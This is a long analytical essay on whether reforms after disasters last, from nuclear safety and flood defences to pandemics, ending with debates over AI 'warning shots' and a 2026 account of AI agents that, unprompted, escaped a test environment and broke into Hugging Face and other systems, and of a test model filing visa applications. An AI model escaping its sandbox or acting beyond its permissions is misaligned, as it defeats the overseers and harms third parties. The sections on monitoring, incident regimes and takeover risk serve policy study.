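This matters for safety too, because much of the electricity came from coal instead. By a widely used European estimate, air pollution and accidents from coal power kill about 25 people per terawatt-hour. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill around 200 people annually. Modern American coal plants are cleaner than that estimate assumes, but even at a tenth of the rate, replacing a few dozen reactors with coal would have killed more people over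 forty years than Three Mile Island did by any reasonable estimate. The reforms could have been right for the existing plants while the country became too afraid of nuclear power.

### Nuclear regulation in 2025 and 2026

That argument now affects the regulator. In 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, requiring the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went much further, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, revise its regulations as a whole, and reconsider the assumption that even small doses of radiation do some harm. He also ordered staff cuts. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a public reason.

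Another order directed the Department of Energy to approve experimental reactors itself, without an NRC licence, with the goal of having three running by 4 July 2026. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had loosened its safety and security requirements for these reactors without telling the public.

Faster licensing is a reasonable aim. The two reactors that the NRC approved in Georgia in 2012 started up about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, although construction problems caused much of the delay. But the effect on the regulator's independence is worrying. The Kemeny Commission had complained that the agency was too concerned with helping the industry grow, and the Department of Energy now both promotes the experimental reactors and judges whether they are safe.

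INPO is private, so none of these orders abolishes it, and its members still have reason to fear one another's mistakes. But new companies are entering the business with designs that INPO has never inspected in operation. If one of these companies ignores INPO's advice, as the owner of Peach Bottom did, the industry will again need a regulator willing to shut a plant down.

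## What separates reforms that lasted from reforms that faded

Dutch dikes and American nuclear plants have little else in common, but both are inspected on a schedule, and the money for inspections doesn't depend on how worried the public is. Canada's respirators had neither regular inspections nor secure funding, and they expired. Those two factors could explain why reforms lasted or faded in these three cases, but they fit some of the other cases badly.

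The table compares nine reforms. The first four columns show how each reform did on the tests of durability, and the other five list conditions that might explain the results. "Supporters" are people or organizations that gain from a reform in ordinary years and will defend it. Many entries are judgements.

| Reform | Rules in force | Money and staff | Still exercised | Next shock | Protected money | Supporters | Regular tests | Repeated shocks | Organized opponent |
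|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: epidemic command and hospitals | Yes | Partly | Yes | Good in early 2020, weaker later | No | Few | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea: testing and tracing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good in 2020 | Unclear | Few | Some | Yes | No |
| Canada: masks and outbreak alerts | Partly | No | No | Poor in 2020 | No | Few | No | Mild, 2009 | No |
| France: masks | Weakened | No | No | Poor in 2020 | No | Few | No | Mild, 2009 | No |
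| US: homeland security bodies | Yes | Yes, with some cuts from 2025 | Yes | Mixed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Small ones | Mainly on surveillance |
| US: rules for large banks | Loosened | Cut | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Few | Yes | 2020 and 2023 | Yes |
| US: White House pandemic office | Yes | No | No | Too early to say | No | Few | No | Ebola abroad | Yes |
| Netherlands: flood defences | Yes | Yes, but too little | Yes | No equal test yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near misses | Local |
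| US: nuclear industry inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No equal test yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near misses | No |

The Dutch, nuclear and homeland security reforms kept their rules, funding and practices for more than twenty years. All three had supporters and at least some funding of their own. But none has faced a repeat of the disaster that produced it, so there is better evidence that some less durable reforms work.

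### Money and supporters

The Dutch Delta Fund pays for dikes even in years when floods get little attention, but a reserved budget does not guarantee that work gets done on time. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) found that, among the measures the fund helped pay for, those on the main water system ran an average of three years late. Politicians can also limit protected funding. The Dodd-Frank Act let the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, so the bureau did not depend on Congress's annual spending decisions. In 2025 Congress lowered the limit on what the bureau could draw.

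Eric Patashnik, an American political scientist, puts more weight on who gains from a reform. His *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows six American reforms after they became law. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it did not change how Congress writes tax law. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, and many of them weakened or reversed the reform.

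Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the reform has lasted. The law abolished the board that had protected airlines from competition, and carriers that could not adapt merged or went out of business. The survivors had built their companies around the new rules, so few people had a reason to bring back the old ones.

The Department of Homeland Security fits this account well, because its employees, contractors and many congressional oversight committees all have an interest in keeping it. The nuclear inspection scheme fits too, because every plant owner would suffer from another company's meltdown. Taiwan's epidemic command system is harder to explain this way. Few people gain from it in a normal year, yet it was ready in 2020. Distrust of Chinese information about outbreaks may have motivated Taiwanese officials to maintain it, as pressure from supporters does elsewhere.

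A reform's supporters also have to gain enough from it to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, describe the Model Cities programme of the 1960s, which was meant for about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No city received enough to make the programme worth fighting for, and within a few years the government folded it into another one.

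### Opponents

Each large bank has much more to lose from strict regulation than any one voter has to gain. Patashnik and Zelizer observed in 2013 that Dodd-Frank had left the banks' lobbying power intact and most of the details to regulators, whom the banks could then lobby. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 Dodd-Frank deadlines that had passed.

Patashnik and Zelizer also asked whether people would still see a need for the law if the stock market were booming ten years later. Congress weakened it sooner than that, repealing most of one rule on banks' derivatives in December 2014 and making much larger changes in 2018. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the industry wanted a weaker law more than it wanted repeal, and it has largely got one. They also worried that laws passed mostly by one party are easier to undo, but this mattered less than they feared, since members of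 both parties voted for the 2018 changes.

Patashnik's later work examines angrier opposition. His 2023 book *Countermobilization* argues, according to SoRelle's (2025) review, that a backlash needs a motive, the means to organize, and an opportunity to influence policymakers. The movement against public health powers after COVID-19 had all three. People had lost income, schooling and freedom of movement, they had already organized against the restrictions, and they could turn to fifty state legislatures. SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition is broad enough to include ordinary lobbying, and would reserve the word "backlash" for groups that fear a loss of status. The distinction is useful here because people who think the health agency itself is the threat are much harder to bargain with than banks, which mostly wanted cheaper rules. A regulator can sometimes meet that demand without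 giving up much safety.

Many protections disappear without anyone opposing them. In France and Canada, stockpiled masks expired, and no group could see that it had lost anything.

### Tests and repeated shocks

Regular testing helped in Taiwan, where inspectors check the isolation rooms every year. Testing was not enough at American airports, where screeners did badly in covert tests reported in 2015 and reportedly did badly again in 2017. A test does little good unless somebody has to fix what it reveals. It can also cover the wrong risk, as when the Federal Reserve tested banks for falling interest rates shortly before rising rates ruined Silicon Valley Bank.

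Regular testing has a slight unfair advantage as a possible cause of durability, too, because one of the four tests of durability is whether people still exercise the capability. A reform that includes regular drills will score well on that test almost by definition.

A second shock can prompt reform, but a mild one can teach people that they prepared too much. South Korea, which changed little after SARS and a great deal after MERS, is the best evidence for the idea that countries need a second shock. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was also a second shock, but it left the United States with fewer respirators and France less interested in buying them.

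Texas communities with considerable experience of disasters also showed no evidence of learning after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Taylor, Jeschke and Zarb, in *Analysing the contextual factors that promote and constrain policy learning*, studied 12 communities in the south-east of the state through conversations with 22 local officials. *Policy Failure and Policy Learning*, the comparison of three towns struck by tornadoes, had suggested that experience matters. Towns that flood often may already have made the easy changes, leaving them less to learn from another storm. Taylor and colleagues found more learning where incomes were higher, probably because richer communities can afford the staff to study what happened and act on it.

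In the autumn of 1989, Hurricane Hugo struck South Carolina and the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither disaster changed the agenda of the regional planning bodies there, which included a commission of community leaders in California and a council of local governments in South Carolina. To use the opportunity, a body needed enough authority to act and someone well placed to push a proposal, and it had to regard hazards as part of its job. Open decision-making may also help. After floods in Colorado in 2013, the communities with more open decision-making discussed the problem in more depth and changed more of their policies.

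### What public inquiries can teach

Stark (2019), in *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, uses 100 interviews about four inquiries to dispute the view of many political scientists that inquiries teach governments little. Birkland similarly thinks many official investigations are written for show. The four inquiries followed SARS in Ontario, the 2007 British floods, the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires in Victoria, Australia, and the earthquakes that hit Christchurch, New Zealand, from 2010. Stark chose them partly because a similar emergency later tested the reforms in each place.

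All four inquiries led to practical improvements. Britain put weather forecasters and flood specialists together in a Flood Forecasting Centre, which in the winter of 2013–14 warned of a storm that had not yet formed. Victoria improved its bushfire warnings. When fire destroyed 116 houses around Wye River in 2015, nobody died, although that fire was much smaller than those of 2009. New Zealand created a standard way to inspect buildings after an earthquake, and officials used it in Wellington in 2016. Three of the inquiries also led governments to make one office clearly responsible, much as Taiwan did after SARS.

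The inquiries achieved this partly by recommending things officials could do. The British inquiry costed its recommendations so that ministers would find it hard to refuse them. But this approach meant the inquiries rarely questioned the assumptions behind a policy, and Stark found only two clear cases where they changed what officials valued. An inquiry of this kind can improve a flood warning, but it is less likely to examine whether a country is preparing for the right disaster, and Britain's main problem before COVID-19 was that it had prepared for the wrong one.

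Most of the people Stark interviewed had worked on the inquiries or carried out their recommendations, so they had reasons to think well of the results. The 15 outside experts largely agreed with them, which makes their view more credible. Ontario is the weakest of the four cases. Its improved disease surveillance did well in the 2009 pandemic, but Stark's article appeared a year before COVID-19, and the province's respirators had expired by the time that pandemic arrived.

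### Persistence is not learning

Some scholars are puzzled that any government programme ever ends. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that when an agency closed, its work usually moved to another part of the government. Later research found more turnover. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik cites estimates that an American federal programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and that about 15% end within twenty.

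If 85% of programmes last twenty years, lasting that long is weak evidence that a programme works. The count may also miss some failures. For example, the White House pandemic office could easily have been counted as surviving even while it had no staff, because the law establishing it was still in force.

A reform can last because people benefit from it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Spreading preparedness grants across the United States after 9/11 was a poor way to prepare for terrorism, but it gave officials in many places a reason to defend the grants.

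A sound programme can also end because nobody notices its success. Suppose that testing sewage for viruses prevents one epidemic in thirty years. In the other twenty-nine, the money pays for reports that show nothing unusual. Canada's outbreak warning service had this difficulty, since a manager who saw years of alerts and no disaster at home could easily decide that the analysts should do other work. Patashnik makes a similar point about public health regulations, which can do a great deal of good but win few supporters because people rarely know that they have avoided a disease.

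Relaxing a rule can be a sign of learning, as the Dutch proposal to weaken the standards for some dikes seems to be. The reasons for a change matter more than whether it tightens or relaxes a rule, though they are harder to summarize in a table.

### The limits of the comparison

Nine reforms are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Even if each condition were a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table could contain at most nine. Cause and effect may also run both ways, since a reform that works tends to attract money and supporters.

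Hindsight also affects the entries. Anyone who knows that Canada ran short of masks will look for the moment when its stockpile began to fail. Taiwan cut its hospital network in 2014, and those cuts would look just as foolish today if COVID-19 had filled its hospitals in early 2020.

People remember the disasters that led to reform, and scholars mostly study those. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoids this bias by comparing 85 countries regardless of how famous their disasters were. Between 2007 and 2015, governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk, such as early warning. Countries that suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve their scores more than other countries did, and if anything improved slightly less.

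The scores are rough because governments rated themselves. Australia and New Zealand had unusually heavy losses and reported almost no change, yet Stark found real improvements in both. Better fire warnings in one state or a new way of inspecting buildings could easily leave a national score unchanged. Most of the disasters in the data were also less severe than those in the table. Still, Nohrstedt and colleagues give good reason to doubt that disasters usually lead to reform, and the famous cases probably make reform look more common than it is.

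No study can fill the most serious gap in the evidence, which is how well people prepare for a disaster that would leave nobody able to hold an inquiry. The cases in the table cannot show this because every country came through its disaster with a working government, surviving witnesses and enough money to rebuild.

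## Predictions about how governments would respond to a serious AI incident

Some AI researchers fear that future systems could escape human control and kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. They have therefore debated for years whether a smaller incident would come first, and whether governments would respond well to it. Most of the debate took place in essays and online comments, and it relied on analogies with past disasters because until 2026 few AI incidents had been serious enough to test the predictions.

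### Warning shots, fire alarms and warning signs

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) distinguishes three terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. A warning sign is any event that makes people more concerned about a threat to humanity's survival, even if it harms nobody. In the strictest sense, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that makes people more careful to avoid a worse one, though most writers also use the term for smaller incidents. A fire alarm is an event that shows everyone it is now socially acceptable to act. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was a warning sign, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 was a warning shot in the looser sense.

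The idea of a fire alarm for AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by removing the embarrassment. He argued that no advance in AI would remove it, so people should not wait for one that does.

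Katja Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms often fail to make people act. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. Grace thinks societies usually recognize a danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. If so, governments could act on AI without a single decisive event, and a dramatic incident might not settle the argument.

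### The case for expecting reform

Governments might respond well because an incident makes an abstract danger concrete. *Warning shots* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to the writer's blood test, which prompted an almost immediate change to a diet the writer already knew was unhealthy. In Kingdon's terms, an incident would open a policy window for people who had proposals ready. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened such a window to some extent without a disaster. Several governments set up institutes to study AI safety, but an international summit in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

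The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that an AI disaster, unlike a natural pandemic, would give the public an industry to blame. lc therefore expected a response more like those to Three Mile Island and 9/11, and thought AI research might nearly shut down if the public could blame one company's AI for millions of deaths.

Those precedents are less encouraging than they look, since Three Mile Island explains only part of the American nuclear industry's decline. lc also expected the response to an AI incident to include some equivalent of "a war in the wrong country". Rob Bensinger, commenting on the post, thought an incident could slow or speed up AI development, and doubted that it would rescue a society that was handling the problem badly.

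Another participant in the debate considered a catastrophe that AI had clearly caused and that killed at least a million people in or near a rich country. They thought it more than 50% likely that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a year. Such a halt would be dramatic, but many reforms after other disasters lasted longer than a year and still faded before the next disaster.

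### Reasons for doubt

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concluded that people should not count on governments to respond sensibly to a warning about AI. He based this on the response to COVID-19, which some people suspect began with gain-of-function research, a field that can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares argued that banning this research should be much easier than restricting AI, because few scientists do it and there is little money in it. Yet more than two years into the pandemic, governments were nowhere near a global ban.

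Commenters replied that COVID-19 was only one case. They pointed out that governments had acted against the Y2K computer bug before it could do much harm, and that the United States had helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. COVID-19 is also a weaker test than Soares suggests, because nobody has established that a laboratory caused it. American policy did eventually change in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to end or suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, though there is still no global ban.

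People may also fail to recognize a warning. Gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, argues that "warning shot" is an interpretation of an event, and that people can always interpret the event differently. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, threatened some of its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft patched the chatbot. An AI too weak to do harm will usually look incompetent when it tries, which makes it easy to dismiss. NASA made a similar mistake with the foam that fell from Atlantis.

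Even a deadly incident might not much change how dangerous many people think AI is. In one forecasting study, people who were sceptical about AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. They said that a series of worsening incidents, killing 100,000 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage, would raise their estimate only to about 0.25%. Some may have expected such incidents to provoke a strong public response that would reduce the risk.

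Governments could also draw the wrong lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

They also point out that the United States responded to 9/11 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but only if enough of them were already prepared to do so. Something like this happened to genetically modified food in Europe. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that campaigners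 used against such food in the 1990s, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification.

There may also be no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and they might learn little from it about a stronger one. *Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) considers a lack of warning less likely than it once seemed, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven. A system that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others could attempt something dangerous and fail.

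### Five conditions for an international agreement

One comparison of past shocks, made with AI in mind, covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It suggests that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions hold:

| Condition | Chernobyl | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|
| An established institution can draft a treaty | Yes | Yes |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Not until after the treaty |
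| Harm crosses borders | Yes | Yes, though most of it lay in the future |
| Governments have political reasons to cooperate | Yes | Yes |
| A solution is available | Yes | Partly |

Chernobyl fits the conditions well. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Within five months, countries adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which the Soviet Union already belonged. One requires governments to report accidents that could affect other countries, and the other arranges emergency help. The agency could build on voluntary guidelines it had developed on both subjects in 1983 and 1984.

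However, neither treaty made reactors safer, and countries did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. An international agreement is a policy change that may involve little learning.

The ozone hole fits this pattern less well. In May 1985 scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica and suspected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Two months earlier, countries had adopted a convention that let the UN Environment Programme start negotiating limits on such chemicals, according to Earth magazine's *Benchmarks*. Formal talks began in December 1986, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) describes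 Reagan's handwritten guidance for the negotiations. Progress on alternatives to CFCs also made it easier to act, according to Dialogue Earth.

The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute in 1987. A scientist who flew into it that year told Scientific American that there were several competing theories (*How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*). Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the treaty imposed real costs to prevent dangers that "rested on scientific theories rather than on proven facts". In an earlier account, Benedick says the proof that CFCs had caused the hole came in March 1988. Governments then tightened the treaty, which eventually covered more than 90 chemicals, up from eight.

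Governments can therefore act before they have proof, at least when scientists already have a credible theory and the treaty is easy to strengthen. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Four well-known cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter most, but AI currently meets few of them. No international body for AI has both the technical expertise and the diplomatic standing of the IAEA, and the United States and China are rivals in developing it.

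### Would leaders act to save themselves?

In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), the computer scientist David Krueger argued that AI is better compared with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one, than with past disasters. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting, he argued, because it was unlikely to kill them. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the people in power, so he expected leaders who understood this to treat AI like a possible war. He also thinks job losses could create the political will to restrict AI without any catastrophe.

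Fear for their own safety might make leaders act sooner, but it doesn't ensure they will cooperate. When governments understood the potential of nuclear weapons, their first response was to try to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on terms, and an arms race followed. A leader who fears AI may want a treaty, or to build the most powerful system before a rival does.

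COVID-19 also threatened politicians personally. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, spent several days in intensive care in April 2020, and Trump went to hospital that October. Neither Britain nor the United States has kept all the defences it would need against another pandemic. Krueger could reply that COVID-19 killed a small share of those it infected, so most leaders had little reason to fear for their lives.

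### What may be different about AI

AI changes faster than laws do. In 2024 OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model a low risk for helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Within about seven months it rated another system, Deep Research, a medium risk for both. If a law takes three years to pass and take effect, and a company releases a better model every four months, the company will by then be nine models past the one that caused the incident. A law that targets the details of the old model may do little good, but a duty to report and investigate failures could remain useful.

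Institutional learning also requires a sound account of what went wrong, which may be hard to get after an AI incident. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and it later landed six crews on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what produced it. People may not even agree that AI was responsible. One of lc's commenters imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with experts blaming an AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident. In this scenario, the evidence a year later points to an AI, but the public is unsure and the story is no longer news.

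Much of the evidence would belong to the company under investigation. Investigators can examine the wreckage of a plane crash, but after an AI incident they may need the company's records of what the model did and access to the model itself. The company may not have kept those records, and it has a financial reason to play down what they show, much as Taiwanese hospitals had a reason to hide SARS cases. Krueger has questioned whether outsiders can trust findings when a company relies on AI to help investigate, as OpenAI did in 2026.

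Commercial and national rivalry could turn a warning into a reason to speed up AI development. *Warning shots* cites Sputnik, the first satellite, as an event that changed behaviour, but the United States responded to the Soviet launch in 1957 by spending much more on rockets and science. An AI that broke into a well-defended network would show how dangerous such systems are and how useful they could be to an army. Businesses and hospitals that already depended on a model would also have reasons to prefer a quick patch to a shutdown.

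The greatest difference is that a later failure might leave no survivors. South Korea needed two outbreaks before it prepared well. If, as a made-up example, one in five serious failures of very powerful AI were impossible to survive, the chance of surviving the first two would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The real share would probably rise as the systems became more capable, which would make it more dangerous to rely on repeated shocks to learn from.

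### Preparing an incident regime in advance

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, proposes to set up the investigation before the disaster. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, bases the plan on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, a company writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument.
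2. **Rapid response.** The company tells a government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency coordinates emergency measures if necessary.
3. **Hardening defences.** The agency can examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause. It can then require every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

For example, a company might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit a weakness in a real computer system. If a non-expert then did so with the model's help, the plan would require the company to report it, even if no damage followed. The plan would therefore cover near misses, which organizations tend to ignore. It would also make companies act on one another's failures, a practice that might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

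The plan has weaknesses too. A company could write claims so vague that nothing would contradict them, unless the agency had the expertise to reject them. Ortega would also let one agency both investigate incidents and order changes. American aviation divides these jobs between two bodies so that the investigators can criticize the regulator.

Other proposals focus on noticing warnings and deciding how to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. Some writers suggest asking officials to agree beforehand which events would require action. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended something similar after the swine flu programme of 1976. Officials would then find an incident harder to explain away, though a government could still break the agreement.

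Ortega's plan applies only to publicly released models, though he notes that governments could extend it to models used internally. Without that extension, a company might not have to report a serious incident with an unreleased model.

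## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the response so far

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Nobody had told the models to do this. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed further cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered or probed outside systems without permission.

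These incidents did too little harm to count as survived disasters. They were more like near misses, such as the loss of foam from the space shuttle Atlantis, which NASA barely investigated. The AI incidents got far more attention, but about twenty weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, Congress had not passed a law in response.

### What the companies did

Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a detailed account, which it summarized in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

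OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted several failures. Some of its staff had seen agents acting without authorization in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but not during these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

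OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to software tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold.

Other decisions by OpenAI were less consistent with the lesson. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that about a week after publishing its account, the company released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that was also harder to monitor. The day after the release, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without saying so.

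On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival AI developers, endorsed the essay but made no similar promises.

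OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. In October the company fired three employees, one of whom blamed the dismissals on their concern for safety (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

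### The White House accord

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, but on the 29th he signed an accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee safety, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines.

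In December, the government and the companies agreed that the companies would form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications to the State Department, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report such behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

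The administration had used stronger measures before the Hugging Face incident. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for about two weeks, and it asked OpenAI to delay another. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) traces this change to April, when Anthropic introduced a model whose hacking ability alarmed security officials. The July incident added to that existing concern. The earlier measures also show that the government can restrain a company without a new law, although a later administration could choose not to.

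### Congress before and after the election

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down. A day later another bipartisan group proposed the FRONTIER Act, which covered audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was too detailed to have been written in two days, so its sponsors already had a solution when the problem became prominent, as Kingdon would have expected.

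Congress then went on its summer break. Twenty representatives asked for hearings with little result, and by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committees had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September and held a hearing on the 30th, which Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that existing law might cover some of that damage, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to software.

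Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and by early December three serious bills on frontier AI were before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast models improve.

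Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass any of the three bills. They won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. The three bills have one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.

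### States, courts and other governments

California acted faster. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so this was another case of applying an existing proposal to a new problem. Certifying evaluators will make little difference unless AI companies have to use them or choose to.

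Several lawsuits followed. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Four subscribers to AI services also sued, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Whatever its merits, that suit gives competitors a reason to be wary of coordinating a pause.

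In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and the companies' safeguards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the agency later also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Abroad, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact is still a proposal, which Britain plans to pursue while it leads the G20 in 2027.

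### The dispute over the lesson

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that many people drew the wrong lesson from the Hugging Face incident. She says OpenAI described its own failure in a way that advertised how powerful its models were. If lawmakers accept that description, she argues, they will try to control an unstoppable machine, when the actual problem was a company that had turned off safeguards and faced no outside oversight. She favors mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for tests and liability for harm to others. She also warns that a bad rule can be very hard to replace, as happened with website cookie notices.

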